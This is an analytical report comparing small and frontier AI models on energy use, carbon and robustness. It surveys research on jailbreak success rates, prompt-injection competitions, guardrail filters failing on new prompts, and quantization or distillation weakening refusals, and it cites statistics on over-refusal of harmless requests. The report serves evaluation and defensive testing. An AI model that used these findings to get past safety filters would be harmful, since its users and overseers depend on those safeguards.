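The paper's main measure, accuracy divided by power in watts, can be misleading about carbon emissions. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, but emissions depend on the total energy used. In a test of multi-step computer tasks, the same model drew 295 watts on a Mac and 1,151 watts on a server with eight chips. The Mac took 22 seconds per task and the server took 2, so the Mac used nearly three times as much energy per task, even though it came out well ahead on accuracy per watt.

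On the single questions, data-centre chips gave 1.6 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as the Mac when both handled one request at a time. (All these figures cover the chips alone, and the software that reads their power can be wrong by 10 to 15 per cent.)

The largest savings come from a simulation that routes 80.2 million queries, a day's traffic, between four small models on Macs and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router would use 80.4 per cent less energy than sending everything to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time would save 64.3 per cent, and one that chose correctly 60 per cent of the time would save 48.4 per cent.

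These results are good evidence for using smaller models, but weaker evidence about where to run them. The paper attributes most of the saving to model size, and it did not simulate the same small models in a data centre, where they would probably have saved more. The simulation also assumes that every misrouted query ends up with the large model, which real routers can't guarantee.

### When a phone or laptop saves carbon

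Data centres owe much of their efficiency to batching, or processing many requests together. To produce each token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory, and with batching one read is enough for every request in the batch. In *Intelligence per Watt*, a server chip running an 8-billion-parameter model used 6,449 joules (1.8 Wh) per query when it answered one query at a time, and 548 joules (0.15 Wh) when it answered 64 at once. Batching alone cut energy per query by a factor of nearly twelve, slightly more than the gap between the two models in the advice example.

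A phone serves one person, so it can rarely process requests in batches. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows that each request has a fixed energy cost, which matters most for short requests that a chip handles alone. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, depend especially heavily on batching. Apple's larger on-device model also uses sparse activation, so its energy advantage may be smaller than its low arithmetic per answer suggests.

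Phone chips use so little power that they can sometimes make up for this. An iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision drew 9.5 watts for 37 seconds per query, or about 0.1 Wh. The Mac used more than twice as much energy with the same model. But the phone's answers were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent on the Mac, and few people want to wait 37 seconds for a reply. At 16-bit precision, the phone used about three times as much energy and took a minute and a half.

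Emissions also depend on the local grid. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, using 0.1 Wh on a phone emits 0.04 grams. Google's median prompt uses more than twice as much electricity but emits 0.023 grams by the market-based method, so which one looks cleaner can depend on the method used.

The emissions from making a new phone can far outweigh the carbon saved by running a model on it. Suppose making the phone emits 60 kg of CO2e and each request saves 0.36 grams, as in the advice example. Offsetting those emissions would take about 167,000 requests, or nearly 700 years at 20 requests a month. Few people buy a phone only to run an AI model, but even if AI accounted for just 1 per cent of the decision, offsetting that share would take about seven years. On-device models are therefore most likely to save carbon when they are compact, give short answers and run on phones that people already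 own.

Long outputs also reduce the saving. Yang and Armour compared the same models with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers, and found that reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Each token late in a long output also took two to five times as much energy as an early one. If the advice company's smaller model needed to reason at length to match a frontier model that answered without reasoning, its energy use would rise from 0.1 Wh to about 0.37 Wh, and its tenfold advantage would shrink to less than threefold.

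Moving work to phones can also make a provider's environmental figures look better than they should. Google and Mistral both leave users' devices out of their figures. If a provider using the same method moved a feature from its servers to its customers' phones, its figures would no longer include the electricity the feature uses, even if total consumption rose.

### What extra use takes back

When a service becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, and the extra use cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

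In the advice example the smaller model uses a tenth of the energy, so use would have to rise tenfold to cancel the saving.

| Monthly requests | Energy used | CO2 saved | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 20 MWh | 72 tonnes | 0% |
| 400 million | 40 MWh | 64 tonnes | 11% |
| 1 billion | 100 MWh | 40 tonnes | 44% |
| 2 billion | 200 MWh | 0 | 100% |
| 2.4 billion | 240 MWh | −16 tonnes | 122% |

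The same 10 million people would each have to send 200 requests a month, nearly seven a day, to reach 2 billion. That seems unlikely if they type every question themselves, especially since many users of such apps pay nothing per request and wouldn't notice the lower cost. Reaching 2 billion becomes much easier if the company adds features that run in the background, such as a daily check of everyone's finances. Willison cites an estimate by Simon P. Couch of the electricity used by coding agents, which can process many thousands of tokens on one task.

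There is little direct evidence on the size of the rebound for AI. *Intelligence per Watt* raises the possibility that always-on local agents could increase total energy use, but does not measure it. French-Owen's personalised news page, which became affordable only with cheaper models, is a clear case of new use, but one product can't establish the average effect. At Google, the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while the company's total electricity use grew between 2023 and 2024. These figures are weak evidence of a rebound because the periods only partly overlap and Google runs much more than Gemini.

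A better test would compare the change in a model's use after a large price cut with the change in use of similar models whose prices stayed the same. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 per cent in July, which would be a good case to study if the company released its usage data.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, a figure Yang and Armour cite, and about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The agency's latest outlook, published in November, projects that their use will reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). An earlier IEA projection, which UNU's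 *AI’s Environmental Cost, Made Visible* quotes, was about 945 TWh.

The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's stated policies scenario, one of several possible futures in the outlook. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will meet all their pledges.

Total electricity use is rising even though each request needs far less energy than it did. This does not prove a large rebound, because some of the growth would have happened without cheaper models. Many people are using AI for the first time, and models can now do work that they could not do at any price two years ago.

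Shortages may cause a different kind of rebound. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA says grid connection delays and equipment shortages are limiting data centre growth. If customers are already waiting for computing power, the capacity that one service frees will probably go to another. The advice company would still report a saving of 180 MWh a month, but the data centre might use as much electricity as before.

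### Does carbon alone justify a smaller model?

Switching cuts emissions by 90 per cent, but the carbon saved is worth far less than the money saved. At $200 a tonne, the 72 tonnes are worth $14,400 a month, or 0.4 per cent of the $3.6 million the company saves on its bill. Carbon would have to cost $50,000 a tonne for the two savings to be equal.

More pessimistic assumptions about electricity don't change this much. The company would avoid 115 tonnes, worth about $23,000, at the dashboard's 640 grams per kWh, and 17 tonnes, worth about $3,400, at Google's market-based 94 grams. The 1 Wh figure is also fairly high for an ordinary chat request. If the frontier model used 0.24 Wh, like the median Gemini prompt, even eliminating all of its electricity use would avoid only 19 tonnes. If the company routed 15 per cent of requests on to the frontier model, average energy would be 0.25 Wh per request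 and the saving would fall from 72 tonnes to 60.

Small carbon savings per query add up at scale, but so does the harm from extra mistakes, so a larger scale does not make carbon more important relative to errors. *Intelligence per Watt* estimates that routing could save terawatt-hours a year across billions of daily queries, which would matter to the climate. For individuals, Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, concludes that using chatbots is a small part of most people's carbon footprint.

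Operators can also cut carbon without moving to a weaker model. Yang and Armour found that most of the setups they tested used more energy than another that scored at least as well, by a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times. Storing a model's parameters at 8-bit precision saved about a quarter of the energy with no measurable change in overall score. An operator worried about emissions should probably start with changes like these, and with turning off reasoning where it adds little.

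The carbon saved is still a benefit, and it can reasonably decide the choice between two models that are equally safe and cost about the same. But it can't outweigh many mistakes, because it is worth only about $0.00007 per request. If a bad answer does $1 of harm on average, one extra bad answer in every 14,000 requests would cancel the saving.

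## Testing whether the smaller model is less robust

One extra bad answer in every 14,000 requests would cancel the carbon saving, but no practical test could detect so small a difference. If the frontier model fails on 1 per cent of requests, detecting it would take about 30 million test prompts for each model. Larger gaps are much easier to find. If, for illustration, the advice assistant failed on 1 per cent of requests with the frontier model and 2 per cent with the smaller one, a company could check for that gap for a few thousand dollars.

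The test has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure before seeing any answers.
2. Fix the exact version that users will get, including its compression, reasoning setting, filters and router.
3. Collect a random sample of real requests, then add reworded and translated versions, requests with missing or wrong facts, and hostile prompts.
4. Send the same prompts to both models, several times each.
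5. Grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and have people check a sample of the grades.
6. Report a failure rate for each kind of input, with its margin of error.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

For the advice assistant, an answer could count as a failure if someone who followed it would probably lose money or miss a deadline. Guessing at a missing fact instead of asking for it would count too, but a clumsy or long-winded answer wouldn't. (Some failures do far more harm than others, which calls for a separate calculation.)

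The definition of failure can matter more than the choice of model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 hostile prompts to each of seven open-weight models and used another model to grade the answers. The failure rate was 29.1 per cent when they counted every answer with some harmful content, and 2.6 per cent when they counted only answers with usable harmful content. If a rule set the limit at 5 per cent, all seven models would fail under the broad definition and only one under the narrow one. They chose the broad definition after seeing the grader's results. An operator with money at stake could do the same and pick a definition that its model passes.

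Robustness tests need to count refusals of harmless requests separately, because a model that refused everything would never give bad advice. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models, which refused between 0.26 and 40.7 per cent of harmless requests. That rate was almost uncorrelated with how often they complied with harmful ones (−0.03). The model that refused 40.7 per cent of harmless requests still complied with 11.7 per cent of harmful ones, so frequent refusals are not evidence of robustness.

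### Choosing the prompts

Public test prompts can make a service look safer than it is. Many services block harmful requests or answers with filters, which are often small language models themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters, and all of them did worse on new prompts than on public ones. The smallest drop in accuracy was about 6 points, and the largest was 57, for the filter with the highest overall score. An operator should therefore write new prompts and keep them private.

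The prompts also need to vary in ways that seem trivial. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to sort short texts, such as news items by topic. Moving the instruction away from the text cut accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points, although both layouts are natural. The same change made little difference on longer reasoning questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) also reports that changing individual words lowers scores in several model families, by amounts that vary between families. A test that uses one neat template therefore measures how the model handles that template, which the assistant's 10 million users won't follow.

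If the assistant routes 15 per cent of requests to the frontier model, testers should grade the answers users receive after routing, not the smaller model's answers alone. They should report a separate failure rate for hostile prompts, because an average across hostile and ordinary requests would depend mainly on how many hostile prompts they included.

### Checking the grader

Most operators can't grade thousands of answers by hand, so they usually have another model do it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that an automatic grader found harm in 21.1 per cent of one model's replies, while human labelling found it in 38.3 per cent. Much of the gap probably came from replies that hit a length limit just as they were starting to comply. Kaya did all the human labelling, so the human figure is uncertain too.

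Simple graders can show false differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman also used a grader that looked for standard refusal phrases. It gave Llama 3 8B a failure rate of 16.8 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 40.8 per cent. With a model as the grader, the rates were 17.2 and 18.4 per cent. The phrase list had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own software, which made accuracy appear to collapse when models explained their reasoning before answering. Changing only the scoring rule removed most of the apparent drop.

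Using a second model to check the grading can catch some of these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, then had a different model review the answers marked wrong. It flagged only 3 per cent of them as possibly right. This suggests that few right answers were marked wrong, but people should also check a random sample of the answers marked right. If the grader missed half of the smaller model's failures, a failure rate of 2 per cent would be measured as 1 per cent.

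A grader that wrongly fails good answers also distorts the comparison. If it failed 1 per cent of good answers from both models, the larger model's measured failure rate would rise from 1 to about 2 per cent, and the smaller model's from 2 to about 3 per cent. The smaller model would then appear to fail 1.5 times as often as the larger one, instead of twice as often.

### How many prompts are enough

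Suppose a model passes every one of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. After 2,300, it could be as high as 0.13 per cent, or about 260,000 failed requests a month for the advice assistant.

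Comparing two models takes more prompts, because both measured rates are uncertain. If the models' failures are independent, the approximate number is:

prompts per model ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of finding a difference where none exists, at 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of finding a real difference, at 80 per cent. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per model.

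A typical result would be 23 failures for the frontier model and 46 for the smaller one, with a 95 per cent interval for the gap of about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. That would be good evidence that the smaller model is worse, but it wouldn't show precisely how much worse.

Small tests are unreliable at these rates. With 300 prompts per model, the operator would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the gap. In about one such test in five, the smaller model would appear at least as robust as the frontier model.

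For a large service, the full test is cheap. At the example's prices, running 2,300 prompts once costs $46 with the frontier model and less than $5 with the smaller one. Having people grade all 4,600 answers at two minutes each would take about 150 hours and cost roughly $6,000 at $40 an hour, compared with a saving of $3.6 million a month. The same test is much harder to justify for the small firm, which saves about $150 on its 10,000 requests a month.

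Several things can change the number needed:

- **Related prompts.** Four versions of one question provide less information than four unrelated questions. Kelly and colleagues measured the correlation between results on related questions at 0.09 to 0.20 for the better models. With groups of four, that would raise 2,300 prompts to between about 2,900 and 3,700.
- **Shared prompts.** When both models answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the smaller model failed wherever the frontier model did, and on as many other prompts again, about 800 would be enough. If their failures were unrelated, the operator would still need about 2,300.
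- **Languages.** Checking for the same gap separately in five languages takes about 11,500 prompts per model.

A rule should set the largest acceptable gap in robustness in advance and make the operator show that the true gap is smaller. If it instead accepted "no significant difference" as a pass, it would reward companies for running small tests, which can miss real differences. Kaya used this approach with a margin of 5 percentage points, which is far too loose for an advice assistant that fails on 1 or 2 per cent of requests. If both models really fail 1 per cent of the time, an operator would need about 4,900 prompts per model to show that the smaller one is less than half a percentage point worse.

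### Does size protect against hostile prompts?

Larger models tended to resist hostile prompts better in Niloy and Rahaman's comparison, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between size and failure rate was −0.64, with a *p*-value of 0.12, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12 per cent of the time if size and failure rate were unrelated. With only seven models, the correlation would have to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the comparison can't rule out a strong effect of size. It also used one answer per prompt, and nobody had validated the grader against human labels.

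Size alone is a poor guide to robustness in the individual results. Mistral 7B failed on 62.0 per cent of prompts and Llama 3 8B on 17.2 per cent, though they are almost the same size. Llama 3.2 3B, with less than half as many parameters as either, failed on 30.8 per cent.

There is better evidence that size helps with misleading examples. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters on prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples, and larger models generally coped with more of them. However, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one with 7 billion.

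In some model families, models in the lower to middle part of the size range are the weakest. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, asked 19 models how confident climate scientists were in particular claims, while a user insisted on a wrong answer. This resembles someone telling an advice assistant that they are sure they qualify for a benefit. Without supporting evidence, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 52.9 to 4.3 per cent under the most damaging kind of pressure. Giving it the full evidence raised accuracy to 58.6 per cent, but partial evidence made some Llama and Gemma models give way more often.

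Some results even favour smaller models. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models and found that the smaller ones tended to refuse hostile requests more often. A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand a request. Niloy and Rahaman's grader labelled confused answers separately, which helps to distinguish such a model from one that recognises danger.

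Even within one family of filters, the smaller model can classify more prompts correctly overall and still be more vulnerable to a particular trick. In the 2025 guardrail comparison, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was right 59.9 per cent of the time and the 8-billion version 48.4 per cent. But *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that the smaller version was easier to fool with one kind of manipulation, by an average of 7.5 per cent.

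Frontier models can also differ widely in robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 frontier models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent depending on the model, and capability was only weakly linked to robustness.

Training probably explains much of this variation. A model learns most of its knowledge from a huge body of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, a stage called post-training. Size may help a model recognise an unusual request, but post-training strongly affects how it responds. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how stable 15 models' moral judgements were when the models played different characters.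 The most stable model was about 33 times as stable as the least stable. Model family explained nearly all of the variation and size explained none, a pattern the paper attributes mainly to post-training.

A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a smaller model is easier to misuse, or that a good result for one model applies to others of the same size.

### What compression and retraining change

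Experiments that alter a model without changing its number of parameters give more direct evidence that robustness depends on more than size. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six models at different levels of precision. In ten of these versions, the quality of ordinary answers fell little or not at all, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points.

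Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop in refusal rate, falling 68 points after compression to 4 bits with a method called GPTQ. Its main quality score rose by more than 8 points. A company that tested the original for safety and the compressed version only for quality would have approved the compressed version.

The compression method matters as well as the number of bits. Of the eleven versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, two common 4-bit methods, seven refused far less often while their quality held steady. None of the six versions in Q4_K_M, a different 4-bit format, showed this pattern, and 8-bit versions changed refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points. All the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently. The results also depend on grading by other models.

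Kaya found that compression can also make a model refuse more. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 per cent of 400 hostile prompts, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests that resembled hostile ones. On a different test, Qwen 2.5 3B's harmful response rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent after compression. A third model showed no significant change on either test.

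Kadadekar had found that the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same Llama model refused over 20 points less often. Differences in compression methods and prompts could contribute to the disagreement. Kaya also added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. On average, these had almost no effect, so the changes depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, not just their size. Q4_K_M left both Llama and Qwen largely unchanged, in line with Kadadekar's results. A label such as "4-bit" therefore isn't specific enough for a safety test, which has to use the file that the operator will run.

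Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on ordinary instructions with help from larger teacher models. They formatted the training data either as plain text or in the model's usual chat format, which marks each speaker's turn. For each model, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where that percentage rose most.

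| Student model and test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat format also produced the biggest gains in usefulness, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have picked the less safe version each time. Even without the teacher, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on the same data in chat format raised Gemma's rate to 53.2 per cent. Small organisations that retrain a model on their own harmless documents could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

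Teaching a student to copy a safer model's refusals doesn't always work either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained this way became easier to misuse. When the training used only simple refusals, the success rate of hostile prompts fell by 1.7 and 6.7 points in two students but rose by 7.0 in the third. All three also became worse at mathematics. Better training data can apparently fix some of the safety loss, but a developer has to test each student to see whether it did.

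A student can inherit traits that aren't visible in its training data, so inspecting the data isn't enough. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a teacher with altered behaviour passed traits to a student through unrelated text. Average accuracy can also miss changes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) cites work that found behavioural differences of up to 62 per cent between distilled coding models and their teachers, which accuracy tests had missed.

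### Consistency and guessing

Size seems to matter more for consistency than for refusals. Kelly and colleagues arranged 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants and ran each question six times. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
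| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna belong to the same generation, yet Luna made about eight times as many errors on a single try. The test overstates how often either would fail in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. More than half of the questions also include an image, and an advice assistant may seldom need to interpret images. But Luna also did badly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, most of which are text, getting 30.0 per cent of groups fully correct compared with 92.5 per cent for Astra.

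Five small models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure, such as reordering letters. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer. This kind of mistake would be particularly confusing in advice, and a user who skipped the working would see only the wrong answer.

A larger model isn't always more consistent, even within one company. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon got 85.8 per cent of groups fully right, compared with 80.5 per cent for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the margins of error overlap.

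Turning off reasoning to save energy could make consistency much worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 44.7 per cent of groups fully right when it reasoned at length and only 8.0 per cent when it didn't reason. A low reasoning setting recovered 78 per cent of the difference, so an operator may not need the highest setting. Energy and robustness tests should use the same setting, or a company could report the energy use of one setting and the failure rate of another.

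Size predicts robustness much less well among small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters with several wordings of each task and found no reliable relationship between size and consistency. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, the accuracy of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini varied by 8 points between its best and worst wordings, while that of the larger Mistral 7B varied by 50. This is compatible with the results from Kelly and colleagues, who compared small models with frontier ones.

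Tests need to measure guessing separately from accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can give wrong answers at very different rates. Suppose both answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. The first declines to answer the remaining 10 per cent or asks for more information, while the second declines 1 per cent and gives people wrong answers to 9 per cent.

Small models often state high confidence in wrong answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five of them on difficult questions with ten possible answers. The models got between 16 and 29 per cent right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The probabilities they assigned to their answers were a better guide, though still unreliable for some models. An operator that asked such a model whether it was sure would often get false reassurance, and a router that relied on its stated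 confidence would let many wrong answers through.

Heavy compression may make models more likely to guess when they lack the information to answer. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on questions about people, some of which didn't contain enough information for an answer. At 3-bit precision, the rate at which the models chose "unknown" fell by 17.4 per cent. They also gave stereotyped answers to between 6 and 21 per cent of the questions that had shown no bias at full precision. Few operators would use 3-bit precision for financial advice, but the result is a good reason to include unanswerable questions when testing any compressed model.

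### What a single result can miss

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes those choices. A different seed can turn a pass into a failure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run puts 7.6 per cent of prompts in the wrong category, safe or unsafe, and recommends at least ten runs when a deployment decision depends on the result.

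Average scores vary much less between runs than individual results do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that only 79 per cent of test runs gave the same verdict with all three seeds, but the models' overall scores hardly changed. Testing a new prompt therefore usually improves an estimate of the overall failure rate more than rerunning an old one. Repeated runs matter more when one particular failure would be serious, because someone who gets a refusal can ask again.

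A good result can also go out of date. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, and the newer Qwen model refused more often. An operator that tests only one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) therefore knows little about how robust the next one will be, which is a particular problem for models that update in the background, like the one in Chrome.

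An acceptable average can hide a group of users for whom the model often fails. The smaller model's 2 per cent failure rate could mean that it fails on 1 per cent of most requests but on 21 per cent of the remaining twentieth, perhaps those in a less common language. A random sample of 2,300 prompts would include about 115 from this second group, with around 24 failures. The operator would notice the problem only if it reported that group's failure rate separately.

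Very rare failures may not appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate their likelihood. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, even if it never does so in an ordinary run. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so testers can estimate how high it would be with many more. The method worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. At that ratio, a test of 2,300 prompts would cover 2.3 million requests, or about eight hours of the advice assistant's traffic. To cover a full month, the company would need about 200,000 test prompts.

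## Estimating the harm across all uses

Some failures cost a person a few cents and others cost a year's benefits, so a failure rate can't show on its own how much harm a model does. A company or regulator can estimate the harm by multiplying four numbers:

harm per month = requests × failure rate × chance that someone acts on a failure × average harm when they do

The calculation compares two models by the difference between their failure rates. In the advice assistant example, an increase from 1 to 2 per cent of 200 million requests adds 2 million failures a month. Each of the 10 million users would encounter one extra failure every five months on average, so few would notice that the service had got worse. Yet if failures were independent, the share of users who encountered at least one in a given month would rise from 18 to 33 per cent.

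Suppose, again as an illustration, that people act on half of the extra failures. The harm then depends on what they were asking about.

| If every request were like this | Harm when someone acts on a wrong answer | Extra harm per month |
|---|---|---|
| Which pack of batteries is cheaper? | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| When is this bill due? | $20 | $20 million |
| Should I give up this benefit? | $1,000 | $1 billion |

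The smaller model saves $3.6 million a month, or $3.60 for each extra failure that someone acts on. That saving easily justifies using it for the batteries but does not come close to justifying it for the benefits.

Most services get a mixture of high-stakes and low-stakes questions. If one request in 300 were about giving up a benefit and the rest were about batteries, the extra harm would come to about $3.5 million a month, almost as much as the saving, and the benefit questions would account for $3.3 million of it. Sending those 667,000 questions straight to the frontier model would cost only about $12,000 a month more, but the company would have to recognise them first. A cascade escalates a question when the small model's confidence in its answer seems low, which has little to do with how much harm a mistake would do, so the company would need a separate check for high-stakes subjects.

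These sums assume that the smaller model fails equally often on every kind of question, which is probably optimistic. In the *Intelligence per Watt* tests, local models did much worse on business and finance questions that needed reasoning than on ordinary chat.

### How reliable the four numbers are

Even the number of requests can be uncertain. For the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches and found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, were right 91 per cent of the time with the newer of two models. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) combines that rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get about 225 billion wrong summaries. But 9 per cent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the lower figure makes sense only if about half of all searches produce a summary.

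Google says the study has "serious holes", and the questions came from a benchmark rather than real searches. Nothing shows that the model behind the summaries is small. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers elsewhere. The 225 billion is therefore an estimate of errors, and the harm they cause could be much smaller.

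A model's failure rate can also change when real people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in February 2026, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group.

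The people had to decide what to tell the model and what to make of its reply, and a test that sends complete questions to a model skips both steps. The gap between a frontier model and a smaller one could therefore be narrower in practice than in a laboratory test if most failures come from the conversation, or wider if the smaller model is worse at asking for missing facts. An operator can find out which is true only by testing with people.

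The chance that someone acts on a wrong answer is the hardest of the four to measure. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of them said they had followed its advice, as did more than 60 per cent when the stakes were high. But nearly 60 per cent of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies said the same, so "following advice" probably includes some very small steps.

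A review of the trial found that only 0.09 per cent of the model's replies were potentially harmful, and a filter had stopped those from reaching anyone. The trial therefore measured how often people follow mostly good advice. They may be more likely to ignore bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. That is only partly reassuring, because a language model can write a convincing justification for a wrong answer.

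Experiments with financial decisions suggest lower figures. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which the typical person who changed their portfolio made only about half of the change the AI recommended. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were about the same in all three groups.

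One half is therefore a reasonable guess for the advice assistant, though anything from 10 to 75 per cent seems possible. To cancel the saving, the failures that someone acts on would have to cause an average of $18 of harm each at 10 per cent, or $2.40 at 75 per cent. The mix of questions matters more than this uncertainty, because the harm in the table varies by a factor of 5,000.

There is little good evidence on how much people lose. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey by a price-comparison company, reports that 23 per cent of AI users in the UK say wrong chatbot advice has caused them a real problem, such as a financial loss or a health scare. This is weak evidence because it comes from a commercial survey and relies on people correctly identifying the chatbot as the cause. Calculating the missing number in the formula would also require the size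 of the losses and the number of questions people asked.

### Harm from ordinary use

Some of the best-documented failures of a small model come from Apple's notification summaries, which a model with about 3 billion parameters writes on the phone. In late 2024 the feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* lists other summaries that the BBC complained about, including one that falsely reported a man's death. Apple turned off the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

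It kept them for personal and professional messages. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model on the kind of ambiguous text such messages can contain. About 70,000 invented scenarios each included two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. The model assigned the pronoun to one of them 77 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In another 900 scenarios, on subjects such as sexuality and disability, it invented a link 15 per cent of the time. For example, one text said that one of two clients had tested positive, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client.

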